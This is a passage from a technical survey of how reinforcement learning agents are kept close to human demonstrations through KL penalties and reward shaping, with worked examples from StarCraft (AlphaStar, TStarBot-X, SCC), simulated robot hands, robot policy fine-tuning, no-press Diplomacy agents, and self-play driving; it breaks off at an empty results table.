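AlphaStar's final agents reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races. On average they were rated about 2,350 points above the policy trained to imitate human games. The penalty was still pulling them towards that policy, but the gain shows that it didn't confine them to the level of the players they had copied. Each race's final rating is based on 30 games, of which Zerg and Terran each won 18. Opponents didn't know they were playing AlphaStar, so the matches don't show how it would do against a human who had studied it and played it again.

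The agents still played in unfamiliar ways despite the penalty. Diego Schwimer, a professional player whom DeepMind consulted, described AlphaStar's strategies and style as entirely its own.

### The pseudo-rewards as shaping

The KL penalty is only one of the ways AlphaStar's training guides its behavior. The pseudo-rewards for following z are ordinary reward shaping, and they reward the agent for resembling a human game whether or not this helps it win.

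They also fall outside Ng and colleagues' guarantee, even in the most favourable version, where the agent would receive a reward at each step equal to the fall in its distance from z. This looks like a potential-based reward, with the negative distance as the potential. Without discounting, the rewards over a game would add up to the total fall in distance, which depends on what the agent built. To leave the optimal policy unchanged, the designer would have to set the potential to zero at the end of the game, which would cancel the whole bonus.

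The bonus is at least bounded. The bicycle rider could earn another 40 points with every lap, but an agent can't get closer to a human build order than an exact match, so at worst it will follow the human plan too closely.

Rewarding the agent for following z could make it lose games. Suppose the sampled z calls for an early attack, and the agent sees that its opponent has prepared for one. Changing plan would raise its chance of winning from 40 to 60 per cent, and so its expected reward from −0.2 to 0.2. If departing from z forfeits 1 point of pseudo-reward, the agent does better to attack anyway. If the pseudo-reward is active only a quarter of the time, and the policy has no input that reveals when, the expected loss falls to 0.25 and changing plan becomes the better choice. Random switching weakens the distortion but doesn't remove it, since a large enough pseudo-reward would still make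 the agent attack.

Vinyals and colleagues also trained a separate value function for each pseudo-reward. A single function for all rewards would mix up winning with resemblance to z, and would have to average over whichever pseudo-rewards were active. Separate functions keep the prediction of the game's result separate from the pseudo-rewards. This makes learning steadier, but the policy is still updated on every reward, so it is still pulled towards z.

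The unconditioned mode probably does the most to limit the harm from a habit of following z too faithfully. In some training games, the agent received no z and no reward for following one, so it was free to choose its own strategy. The online matches used this mode. The habit therefore hurts the tested agent only if it carries over from the conditioned mode, which can happen because both modes share one network.

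Another remedy is to train auxiliary agents on shaped rewards and the main agent only on the sparse one. Weights & Biases' *Action Guidance* describes experiments with this approach in a simplified real-time strategy game. The aim is to learn as quickly as with shaped rewards while the main agent optimises the true objective.

### TStarBot-X and a weaker z

Han and colleagues at Tencent rebuilt AlphaStar with far less computing power, using 288 GPUs to DeepMind's 3,072 TPU cores. They trained only Zerg against Zerg, on 309,571 human games. Their supervised policy beat the elite bot 90 per cent of the time. In the league training that followed, the agents kept getting stronger, but within five days they used only a very limited variety of strategies.

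One problem was that the main agent's play depended less and less on the z it was given as reinforcement learning went on, even though the pseudo-rewards for following z were active a quarter of the time, as in AlphaStar. Resetting exploiters to the supervised policy also failed. Giving them as many training steps between resets as DeepMind did would have taken more than ten days each time, and with fewer steps, they could hardly catch up with the main agent, which kept improving.

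Han and colleagues responded by using more human data and more ways of keeping agents close to it. They trained six further versions of the supervised policy, each on games that featured a particular unit or strategy, and used them as starting points for specialised exploiters. Each of these exploiters had a KL penalty towards its own starting policy, with a larger weight than the other agents' penalty. For the other agents, the penalty towards the supervised policy applied only in the first four minutes of a match. This covers the opening, when players commit to a strategy, and lets agents learn later fighting from the reward without the penalty.

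Han and colleagues also wrote some of the reference policy by hand. For example, a Zerg player who sees enemy flying units should prepare Hydralisks, which require a building that itself requires another building. A human learns this from the game's instructions, but an agent may face the decision once in thousands of steps. They coded a few such rules and added a penalty, KL(expert || pi), that applies only in the states the rules cover. They report that without it the agent failed to explore many critical strategies. The rules don't have to be optimal, because the designers can remove the penalty once the agent has tried the recommended actions, and the reward then determines whether the agent keeps using them.

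After about eight days of training, the agent beat a Diamond league player 5–0. It then beat two players in the higher Master league, one 5–0 after about 26 days and the other 4–1 after about 33 days, when training ended. Neither Master player specialised in Zerg.

### SCC and the limits of imitation

Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) had more success with a similar method in *SCC*. Their agent, StarCraft Commander, played Terran against Terran on one map and gathered about 30 years of game time per agent, compared with 200 for AlphaStar. The researchers added a KL penalty towards the supervised policy to stop the agent from drifting away from human play, and they also used pseudo-rewards for following z.

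Supervised learning needed surprisingly few demonstrations. Policies trained on 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 games all peaked at win rates slightly above 70 per cent against the elite bot. Training on about 17,000 games by stronger players raised the peak to around 85 per cent, so better games helped more than extra ones. The largest set did help when training batches were larger, and after a final stage on 3,458 winning games by strong players, the policy won over 97 per cent of its games.

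Wang and colleagues also found that the agent only partly followed the strategy assigned by z, which they attributed to having few human games for each of several hundred values of z. When agents given different values of z played against the same agent playing freely, their win rates ranged from 35 to 65 per cent. Some values of z therefore made the agent clearly weaker than when it played freely, and others made it stronger, so the free agent hadn't found the best response to its own play.

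The best argument for the pseudo-rewards comes from the exploiters. The reaper rush, an early attack with fast infantry, is common among human players, but exploiters that trained from the supervised policy on wins and losses alone had great difficulty finding it and executing it well. Wang and colleagues then started new exploiters from the current main agent and rewarded them for following a chosen z as well as for winning. These exploiters learned the rush, and the main agent learned to defend against it. The distorted reward does little harm here because an exploiter only has to help train the main agent, even if it plays suboptimally itself.

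The final agents beat two professional champions, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each in a live event in June 2020. Against TIME, SCC landed large numbers of Vikings, fighter aircraft that can also fight on the ground. People seldom play this way, though some players have since adopted it. The agent's average number of actions per minute also rose during reinforcement learning, from 250 to about 400, which is still comparable to top human players. The penalty evidently slowed the agent's departure from human play but did not prevent it.

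### Whether StarCraft needs human data

TStarBot-X and SCC both depended on human games, and so did much smaller projects. In one, researchers trained an agent on a single machine with four GPUs. They extracted action sequences from expert games and let the agent choose among them, which cut the number of possible actions by a factor of about ten.

Human data may not be necessary, since OpenAI Five, an agent for the team game Dota 2, beat professional players without learning from human games. As Vinyals and colleagues point out, it relied on handcrafted rewards, and it played under simplified rules with a restricted choice of characters and some hard-coded behaviour. It also used enormous resources, including 172,800 processor cores by Han and colleagues' count. Dota 2 resembles StarCraft in its length and hidden information, so OpenAI Five is the closest thing to a test of using handcrafted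 rewards in place of demonstrations. The AlphaStar ablation didn't include such a test, because its only agent without human data learned from the win-or-loss reward alone. That agent reached a rating of just 149, which leaves open how well a carefully shaped reward would have worked.

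## Robot hands and demonstrations in place of shaped rewards

In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) compared handcrafted rewards with demonstrations on a simulated robot hand. They trained the hand on four tasks, once with shaped rewards and once with a bare reward for success plus 25 demonstrations per task.

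### Four tasks for a simulated hand

The simulation copies ADROIT, a five-fingered robot hand with 24 independently moving joints. At each step the policy receives the joint angles and the positions and orientations of the object and its target, and it outputs a desired position for every joint. The tasks are:

- **Relocation.** Pick up a ball and carry it to a target. The ball and the target start in random places.
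- **Pen.** Turn a pen in the hand until it matches a target orientation.
- **Door.** Undo a stiff latch and swing the door fully open. The policy gets no information about the latch and has to learn how it works by trial and error.
- **Hammer.** Pick up a hammer and drive a nail all the way into a board, against friction of up to 15 newtons.

Rajeswaran and colleagues found that under a sparse reward for success, a policy exploring at random learned only the pen task. It never succeeded at the other three tasks, so it learned nothing on them.

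They then wrote detailed shaped rewards and tried two algorithms. DDPG, which learns action values from stored experience, failed despite considerable tuning. A natural policy gradient, which raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and limits how far each update can move the policy, learned all four tasks.

### Cloning, then a demonstration term that fades

For three of the tasks, a person wearing a headset and a glove that recorded finger movements performed the demonstrations in virtual reality. Rajeswaran and colleagues added random noise of up to 0.1 radians to the joint commands so that the recordings would cover more than one path. The pen task was too difficult to demonstrate this way because the glove gives no sense of touch, so its demonstrations came from a policy trained for many iterations on a shaped reward.

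Demonstration Augmented Policy Gradient (DAPG) starts by cloning the demonstrations, but the cloned policies usually failed. In the hammer task, a typical one could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. The 25 demonstrations show how to hit the nail, but they were too few for cloning to teach the whole sequence, and the later part is of little use to a policy that can't yet hold the hammer.

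DAPG therefore keeps using the demonstrations during reinforcement learning. At iteration k it updates the policy along

g = sum over the learner's own steps of ∇ ln pi(a|s) × A(s, a) + sum over demonstrated steps of ∇ ln pi(a|s) × w

Here ∇ ln pi(a|s) is the change in the network's parameters that makes action a more likely, and A(s, a) is the advantage, the amount by which the action beat the policy's average in that state. The weight on demonstrated steps is

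w = 0.1 × 0.95^k × (the largest advantage among the learner's own recent steps)

Ideally each demonstrated action would be weighted by its own advantage, but estimating that would take extra trials. The formula instead gives every demonstrated action a weight equal to one tenth of the highest advantage among the learner's recent actions, and shrinks that fraction by 5 per cent at each iteration. After 52 iterations, the fraction has fallen to 7 per cent of its starting value. Rajeswaran and colleagues argue that the demonstrations should stop influencing the update once the policy matches them, and they report that results weren't very sensitive to the two constants.

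The second sum is the gradient of a cloning loss, so DAPG adds a KL penalty to the loss, with the reference as the first argument and a weight that fades during training. Unlike the teacher penalty in kickstarting, this penalty applies only in states recorded in the demonstrations. It also acts directly on action probabilities, which DQfD's large-margin loss does not.

### Hours of robot experience

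Each iteration used 200 two-second attempts, or a little under seven minutes of movement. The table gives the hours of movement each method needed to reach a 90 per cent success rate.

| Task | Sparse reward and demonstrations | Shaped reward | Sparse reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation | 5.77 | 98 | Never |
| Hammer | 6.1 | 50 | Never |
| Door | 4.67 | 16.2 | Never |
| Pen | 3.33 | 96 | 322 |

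Demonstrations cut the time by a factor of 3.5 on the door and 17 on relocation. The largest gain, 29 times, came on the pen task, where the demonstrator had itself learned from a shaped reward. That result shows that a trained policy can pass on its skill cheaply, but it doesn't show that demonstrations removed the need for shaping. The other three tasks do show this. (Rajeswaran and colleagues conclude that training took under five hours, which their own table contradicts for relocation and the hammer.)

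Everything happened in simulation, and the hours don't include time spent resetting the scene between attempts, recording demonstrations, or designing the shaped rewards. Rajeswaran and colleagues call the reward design laborious.

DAPG also clearly beat DDPGfD, which adds demonstrations to DDPG's stored experience and samples them along with the learner's own steps. DDPG had failed on these tasks even with shaped rewards, so the gap may be due more to DDPG than to replaying demonstrations.

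### Natural movement and changed objects

The policies trained on shaped rewards solved the tasks in odd ways. They gripped the hammer awkwardly, used the wrist strangely to undo the latch, and picked up the ball with a finger held out in what Rajeswaran and colleagues call a socially unacceptable position. The DAPG policies moved much more like people. This is a judgement from video because nobody had a formula for naturalness, which also makes naturalness hard to put into a reward.

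The sparse reward is the same for a natural grip and a strange one that works equally well, so the learner tends to keep whichever grip it starts with, and cloning starts it with a human one. The shaped reward contains the designer's guesses about intermediate steps, and a policy can satisfy those guesses with movements the designer never pictured.

To test robustness, Rajeswaran and colleagues trained policies to relocate one object, then changed its mass and size. The policy trained on the shaped reward had overfitted to the original object and did poorly with others, while the DAPG policy worked across a much wider range of masses and sizes. When they also varied the object during training, the shaped reward produced no robust policy in a comparable time, but DAPG produced one even more robust than before.

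They attribute this to the robustness of human strategies, which are hard to express as a reward function. The explanation is plausible, but the two policies differ in both their reward and their use of demonstrations, and the robustness test covers only one task. Training a policy with both a shaped reward and demonstrations would have separated the two effects.

### A reference policy that is too certain

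DAPG applies its demonstration term only to the states and actions in the demonstrations. A KL penalty normally applies in every state the learner visits, including states far from any demonstration. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that a reference policy cloned from a few demonstrations can give high probability to bad actions in those distant states, and that the penalty then harms learning.

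In robot control an action is a set of continuous numbers, and a policy usually chooses each number from a Gaussian, or bell curve. A network outputs its mean and its variance. For one joint, let the learner have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reference μ0 and σ0. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the learner's density at action a is −ln σ − (a − μ)²/(2σ²), and the reference's has the same form. Subtracting them and averaging over the learner's actions gives

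KL(pi || pi0) = ln(σ0/σ) + ( σ² + (μ − μ0)² ) / (2σ0²) − 1/2

The reference's variance, σ0², sits in the denominator. The slope of the divergence with respect to the learner's mean is

(μ − μ0) / σ0²

so the pull towards the reference grows without limit as σ0² approaches zero. Rudner and colleagues prove the same for the gradient that the network's parameters receive.

Suppose the learner's variance is 0.01 and its mean is 0.2 away from the reference's, on a joint whose commands run from −1 to 1. For the last column, suppose also that the action value rises by 1 per unit of movement away from the reference, and that beta is 0.1. The closed-form optimal policy is then a Gaussian whose mean is σ0²/beta away from the reference's mean.

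| Reference variance | KL divergence, nats | Slope for the learner's mean | Distance the best policy moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 23.3 | 200 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 247 | 2,000 | 0.001 |

As the reference's variance shrinks, the optimal policy can hardly move from the reference's mean, even when the reward for moving is large. Training also becomes unstable. If gradient descent adjusted the policy's mean directly, each step would overshoot by more than the last once the step size exceeded 2σ0²/beta, which is 2 in the top row and 0.002 in the bottom row.

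A tiny variance is appropriate in a state where every demonstrator did the same thing. Cloning trains the network to fit the recorded actions closely, but its loss doesn't constrain the variance in states without recordings. Rudner and colleagues plotted the variance of a reference policy cloned from door-opening demonstrations. It was small along the recorded paths and fell to almost zero away from them, although it should have risen there, since the policy had no data to support its mean. It also kept falling as cloning went on.

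To check that low variance alone can cause the harm, they took a reference policy whose mean actions reached 60 per cent of optimal performance on simulated walking tasks, and fixed its variance at 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. Smaller variances led to larger penalties, larger gradients and worse or collapsing returns. They couldn't test variances below 0.001 because of numerical overflow. The penalty here is part of the reward, so the inflated divergences also enter the learner's action values, whose gradients exploded in the same way.

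### Making the reference uncertain where it has no data

Setting a minimum on the variance doesn't solve the problem. It prevents numerical overflow, but the penalty still doesn't account for where the reference is a poor guide. In the table above, a floor of 0.01 still confines the best policy to within 0.1 of the reference's guess. Rudner and colleagues used a floor of about 0.01 in all their experiments with cloned networks, and training still went wrong. Rewarding the clone for entropy, penalising large network weights, averaging several networks and replacing the Gaussian with a heavier-tailed distribution didn't solve the problem either.

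What worked was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the action in a new state from the recorded actions in similar states. Its variance depends on how similar those states are. With a single, noiseless recorded state and a prior variance of 1, the variance at distance d is

1 − exp( −d²/L² )

where L is a length that sets how quickly similarity fades. At a tenth of L the variance is 0.01, at L it is 0.63, and at three times L it is 0.9999. Close to a demonstration the penalty therefore holds the learner tightly to the demonstrated action, and far away it becomes a mild pull that leaves the learner free to explore.

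Rudner and colleagues tested this on three simulated walking and running tasks, with 15 demonstrations each from a trained agent, and on the pen and door tasks, with 25 demonstrations and a reward only for success. It outperformed every other method they tested on the walking and running tasks, and matched or beat them on the hand tasks. On the door task, it reached a steady 90 per cent success rate within 100,000 steps. AWAC, the strongest earlier method, which stays near the data without an explicit reference policy, needed four times as many steps.

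The most informative experiment compared references that had the same mean actions but different variances. The mean actions alone succeeded at the door task about 80 per cent of the time. A policy trained against the reference with the Gaussian process's variance succeeded almost every time. With variances from ordinary neural networks and their usual refinements, success never rose above 20 per cent, far below that of the mean actions alone, and eventually declined.

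On one running task, a single demonstration worked as well as 15. The extra training time is modest for small datasets but grows with their size. With 15,000 recorded steps, a round of training took 46.5 seconds instead of 12. A Gaussian process also needs a sensible measure of similarity between states, as the shaping potential of Brys and colleagues did. Such a measure is feasible for joint angles and object positions but much harder to define for camera images, which Rudner and colleagues leave to future research.

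### Replacing a reward and misjudging a state

Rajeswaran and colleagues found that shaping terms in the reward produced strange grips, and demonstrations let them drop those terms and reward only success. Rudner and colleagues already rewarded only success, but their reference policy distorted the learned behavior. Its variance was too low in states outside its training data, so the KL penalty kept the learned policy as close to the reference there as in states the data covered.

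So a reference policy, like a bad shaping reward, can steer the learner towards poor actions. But the error is easier to locate, because one can check each state's distance from the demonstrations. How strongly the reference pulls the learner also depends on the order of the two policies in the divergence. With the reference first, the denominator contains the learner's variance instead of the reference's, and the slope in the table's last row would be 20, not 2,000. The learner would still be drawn to a bad guess, but less strongly. DAPG avoids the problem more simply by adding no term in unrecorded states, although Rudner and colleagues warn that mixing a cloning loss with a reinforcement learning loss can be unstable.

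Overconfident cloning also causes problems when the cloned policy is only a starting point for reinforcement learning. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) describes how standard cloning puts too much probability on the few actions recorded in states with little demonstration data. The cloned policy then earns little reward in those states, which leaves reinforcement learning little to learn from. The paper proposes training the policy to match the range of behaviour that is plausible given the demonstrations, not just the recorded actions. This is similar to what the Gaussian process does, but it happens during pretraining.

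### Fine-tuning large pretrained robot policies

Much recent robot learning starts from a large pretrained policy instead of 25 recorded demonstrations. Vision-language-action models learn from large collections of demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Trial-and-error training on a real robot is slow and risky, and in simulation it can weaken a model's ability to handle real images.

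Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, use a few real demonstrations to guard against this. They first clone a mixture of 20 to 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones per task. Then they train by reinforcement learning in simulation while adding a cloning loss on the real demonstrations:

loss = reinforcement learning loss + beta × cloning loss on real data

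This resembles DAPG, except that the learner practises in one world and the demonstrations come from another. The table gives average success rates on a real robot arm over four tabletop tasks, for two pretrained models. (The name π0.5 has nothing to do with the reference policy pi0.)

| Training | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning real demonstrations | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Cloning real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% |
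| The same, then reinforcement learning with the real-data loss | 64.0% | 66.1% |

Opening a drawer improved most, with π0.5 rising from 10 to 65 per cent in the last stage. Pushing a named cube stayed hard, at 18 per cent. Each result comes from one trained model over two sessions, with ten attempts at each drawer task per session, so single-task figures are rough. The table compares whole procedures, and the last step adds both simulated practice and the real-data loss, so it does not separate their effects.

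*Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a similar approach for practice on real robots. At every update, it looks up expert demonstrations similar to the robot's latest attempts and mixes them into the batch. The developers report that this kept the actions reasonable and largely avoided the collapse in ability that reinforcement learning often causes. They suspect the collapse comes from a value model whose estimates don't fit the expert's behaviour.

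*ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how long to hold a learner near its starting policy, using smaller networks. They pretrain on recorded data, then continue with live practice and no access to the recordings. A learner-first KL penalty falls linearly from full strength to zero. They tested this method on kitchen and maze tasks and the pen and door tasks, and on three tasks compared it with a constant penalty and with no penalty.

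Without a penalty, success collapsed soon after live practice began. A constant penalty prevented much of the collapse but limited final performance in the maze and kitchen tasks, where the pretrained policy wasn't already strong. The fading penalty best balanced early stability and final performance, as Schmitt and colleagues had found in DeepMind Lab. Cho and colleagues explain the early collapse partly by the action values, which are accurate only near the behaviour they were trained on. Keeping the policy near that behaviour allows time for the estimates to improve.

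The penalty protects only what the pretrained policy can already do, so it made less difference when Cho and colleagues started from weaker policies. On the relocation task with a reward only for success, the pretrained policy scored close to zero, and neither their method nor any other they tried improved it. Rajeswaran and colleagues had solved that task with demonstrations, using the same 25 successful recordings in every update.

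Many current robot policies generate each action by refining random noise over several steps, as image generators do, which makes it harder to control their divergence from the original policy. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) compares a KL penalty added to the loss with a limit built into the refinement process. On two tasks with a target divergence of 0.1, the built-in limit held the policy to the target. The penalised policy diverged well beyond it and its success rate fell, because strong signals from the action values overrode the penalty. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) varies the permitted divergence on ten groups of tasks. On most of them, allowing more divergence made no difference or steadily lowered performance, so a small limit was a safe default. One puzzle task with a larger state space did better with a higher limit.

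In *Beyond Imitation*, Sheng, Bai and colleagues (2026) set the KL penalty to zero when fine-tuning a 174-million-parameter navigation policy in simulated homes. They protected its earlier skills by freezing all but 7 per cent of the parameters and limiting the size of each update. Success in unseen homes rose from 52.0 to 58.7 per cent. Training every parameter gave no gain on average and much less consistent results. On a real four-legged robot, the fine-tuned policy completed 14 of 20 runs and the original policy completed 10, a difference that chance could easily produce. Sheng and colleagues say that dropping the penalty helped, probably by letting the policy adapt to unfamiliar obstacles, but they give no figures for that comparison.

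Their reward is heavily shaped, with seven terms for things like progress, collisions and smoothness. Like the bicycle's bonus, the progress term doesn't penalize moving away from the goal. This does less harm here because training scores each planned path separately and compares it with 15 others from the same position, so the robot can't keep collecting the bonus by going in circles.

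## Diplomacy and staying close to human play

AlphaGo Zero showed that a Go program doesn't need human games. In the board game Diplomacy, more self-play doesn't replace human games, because the best way to play depends on how the other players cooperate.

### Seven players and many conventions

Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. All players write orders for their units, then reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold, move, or support another unit, including another player's. An attack usually needs support, so a player who never cooperates rarely gets far. If nobody wins, players often share the score in proportion to the square of the number of centres they hold. For example, if five survivors hold 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centres, the leader scores 100/250, or 40 per cent. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk,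 so they signal their intentions through their orders.

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so self-play can in principle find a strategy that does well against any opponent. There is no such guarantee in Diplomacy, which has seven players, because a strategy that works among copies of one agent may fail among people.

In Diplomacy, a support order works only if it matches the other player's move. Suppose two allies can attack a province either with the northern unit, supported by the southern one, or the reverse. Both plans are equally good, and the attack is worth 1 if the allies' orders match and 0 if they don't. If human players choose the northern plan 90 per cent of the time, an agent that has settled on the southern plan scores only 0.1 on average with people. The problem doesn't show up in its training reward, because it scores 1 when it plays with its own copies.

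### An agent trained without human games

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human data or reward shaping. They first tested the method on a two-player version of the game, where conventions between allies don't matter. In 26 games against top human players, DORA's average score was 87 per cent, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck.

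In the seven-player game, one agent played against six copies of another. An agent as good as its opponents scores about 14.3 per cent on average. The opponent SearchBot chooses its moves by searching one turn ahead with networks trained on human games.

| One agent | Six opponents | Average score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
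| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-initialised agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-initialised agent | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA performed extremely well when it controlled most of the players but below average when most were other agents. Two runs of the same method that differed only in their random starting points couldn't cooperate with each other. These results are hard to explain by strength alone, and Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play found different stable ways of playing.

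The human-initialised agent started from networks trained on human games, and the network that proposed its moves stayed fixed throughout training. It beat SearchBot easily but did very badly among copies of DORA. Starting parameters can therefore determine which conventions a learner ends up with, but they don't keep it close to human play. DORA's successors kept drifting away from it as training continued, even when they started from a cloned policy.

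### Search with a KL penalty

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) tried to produce play that is both strong and human-like. Policies cloned from human games predict human moves well but usually play worse than the people they copy. Search plays better, but its moves can look unlike a human's.

The first experiments were in chess and Go, where standard tree search already behaves approximately as if it had a KL penalty towards the policy that suggests its moves. When that policy was trained to imitate human players, adding a moderate amount of search raised its accuracy at predicting human moves from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent for strong amateur chess players and from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent for Go professionals. With some settings, search also won over 90 per cent of games against the same policy without search. One likely reason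 search improved the predictions is that strong players also calculate ahead.

Tree search doesn't work when players move simultaneously, so for Diplomacy they developed an algorithm called piKL. Each player i maximises

expected score − beta × KL(pi_i || pi0_i)

where pi0_i is the policy cloned from human games. On every turn, the program samples up to 30 likely actions for each player from the cloned network. It then plays out the turn many times in its head, so to speak, with all seven players adjusting their policies to one another. In each round it draws one action per player and estimates the resulting score with a value network. Each player then updates its policy to

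pi(a) ∝ exp( ( Q(a) + beta × ln pi0(a) ) / ( kappa + beta ) )

Q(a) is the average score that action a would have earned against the actions the other players sampled in earlier rounds. Kappa is a temperature that keeps early rounds varied and shrinks towards zero. Once kappa is negligible, the formula becomes the closed-form optimum for a KL penalty, except that Q depends on what the other players do.

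A very large penalty weight reproduces the clone, while a weight of zero gives ordinary search that ignores human habits. Jacob and colleagues found weights between these extremes that improved on one or the other. With beta at 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone when playing against six copies of it. With beta at 0.001, it beat unpenalised search by about 5 per cent in score and 6 per cent in prediction accuracy. DORA predicted only 29.1 per cent of human moves.

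The size of the weight also affects which plan the two allies in the example can settle on. If both have a weight of 1, they settle on the northern plan and play it about 96 per cent of the time. Below about 0.18, the southern plan is stable too. With a weight of 0.1, two players who have settled on the southern plan would keep playing it more than 99.9 per cent of the time, because each expects the other to do so. A weak penalty on every player can therefore leave the wrong convention in place, while a strong one makes the agent play like a mediocre human.

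### A distribution of penalty weights

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) avoided this trade-off by giving players different weights. In its algorithm, DiL-piKL, each player draws a new weight in every round of the search. In most turns the weight is 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, with equal probability. The search thus accounts for players who keep close to human habits and players who mainly pursue the score. The agent then plays with the lowest weight, 0.0001.

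Mixing the weights also solves the allies' problem. Suppose half of the possible partners have a weight so high that they play like the clone, and the other half have a weight of 0.1. The southern plan is then unstable. Even if every low-weight player started with it, their partners would choose the northern plan 45 per cent of the time. Together with the low-weight players' own small preference for human play, this is enough to move them to the northern plan.

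On the first turn, the agent uses higher weights and plays with a weight of 0.01 so its openings are varied and closer to human ones.

Bakhtin and colleagues used the same search during self-play to train new value and move-proposal networks, keeping the cloned reference policy fixed. They trained two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus. During training, players in Diplodocus-Low had weights of 0.0001 or 0.1, and players in Diplodocus-High had weights of 0.01 or 0.1.

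### The tournament against people

The tournament had 200 games of no-press Diplomacy and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Four agents played 50 games each, always against six people. All players were anonymous, and the people knew that one player was an AI but not which one. The organisers paid participants by the hour instead of by result, to discourage collusion.

| Player | Rank by Elo | Elo rating | Average score |
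|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% |
| Best human | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3% |

The ranking covers the 43 participants, including the agents, who played at least five games, and its margins are one standard error. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that these margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than planned. But DORA clearly did poorly, and the two Diplodocus agents played at least at expert level.

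Three expert players also judged seven anonymised games from each agent. All three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, though one expert called Diplodocus-Low very weak. They wrote that DORA attacked too many players at once and misjudged how people would respond.

The penalty still allowed unusual play. A player named Zijlstra recalled in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that Diplodocus once moved into one of his home centres early in a game, which experienced players often treat as an act of war. Diplodocus finished that game in an extremely strong position.

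Meta's Cicero, also introduced in 2022, plays the full game, in which players negotiate in writing. It used the same kind of search, but its reference policy predicted human moves from the conversation as well as the board. A promise of support could therefore change the moves Cicero expected from a partner. Cicero's planned moves then guided the messages its language model wrote.

### Whether a better model of the partners would be enough

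The reward in these experiments was correct, since the designers wanted a high score and rewarded it. But the best way to score depends on how the other six players behave, which the cloned policy specifies and the rules of Diplomacy don't. In AlphaStar, human games mainly helped the agent find and keep strategies that the win-or-loss reward would eventually have favoured. In Diplomacy, the cloned policy defines part of the problem, because an agent trained only on the score can't learn which of several stable conventions people use.

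One can object that this information is about the partners and should go into a model of them. An agent with a good model could maximise its score against that model. In the example, an agent that knows its ally will choose the northern plan nine times in ten will choose that plan too, without any penalty on its own moves.

BRBot tests a simple form of this idea. Bakhtin and colleagues trained it with a penalty weight of zero, while the other six players always behaved like the clone. In games with people it scored 23 per cent, 3 or 4 points below the Diplodocus agents, a difference within the margin of error. Against a fixed population of other agents, where the margins of error were about one point, it scored 18 per cent and the Diplodocus agents scored 28 and 29 per cent. Two of the three experts rated BRBot's cooperation as poor. The third thought it could cooperate but weakened its signals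 by sending them to every player.

This doesn't settle the question, because BRBot also had a worse model of its partners. A clone makes blunders that people rarely make, so an agent trained against clones learns to rely on those blunders. Diplodocus models its partners as keeping human habits but avoiding obvious mistakes. Neither the tournament nor the population test included an agent that combined this better model with a weight of zero for its own moves.

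Diplodocus came close to being that agent, however. With a KL penalty weight of 0.0001, a move that is a thousand times less likely than another under the clone becomes equally likely to be played if its expected score is just 0.0007 higher. With a weight of 0.1, its expected score would have to be 0.69 higher. The objection is therefore largely right about how the agent chose its own moves during play. But the better partner model came from search with a KL penalty, and the agent learned its values in games where every player had such a penalty. Most of the anchor's benefit probably came through the agent's expectations about other players.

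There is still a reason to penalise the agent for departing from human play. A model of human partners is most reliable in situations that resemble human games, and an agent that maximises its score against the model may steer play into situations where the model is wrong. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) studies Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. It first builds a model of human players with a range of penalty weights, as in Diplodocus, and then trains an agent to respond to that model. The agent is also penalised for deviating from the cloned policy, to keep it from drifting from human conventions.

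### Driving with half an hour of human data

Drivers also rely on conventions that a simple reward leaves out. If simulated cars earn a point for reaching their destination and lose one for crashing, they could all learn to drive on the wrong side of the road. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) trained cars by self-play without human data and found that they exploited the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. Designers can add reward terms for such cases. An earlier system, GIGAFLOW, used nine, each of which needed tuning.

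Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, kept the simple reward and added a reference policy cloned from as little as ten minutes of recorded human driving. They then trained a new policy from scratch over 20 billion steps of self-play, about 63 years of driving, with a penalty in the loss for diverging from the reference. The reference is the first argument of the divergence, and the penalty has a constant weight of 0.075.

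They tested each policy in 10,000 new traffic scenes, both with the policy controlling one car while the other road users followed their recorded paths and with it controlling every agent. An at-fault collision is one the controlled car caused.

| Training | At-fault collisions with recorded drivers | Off-road with recorded drivers | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|
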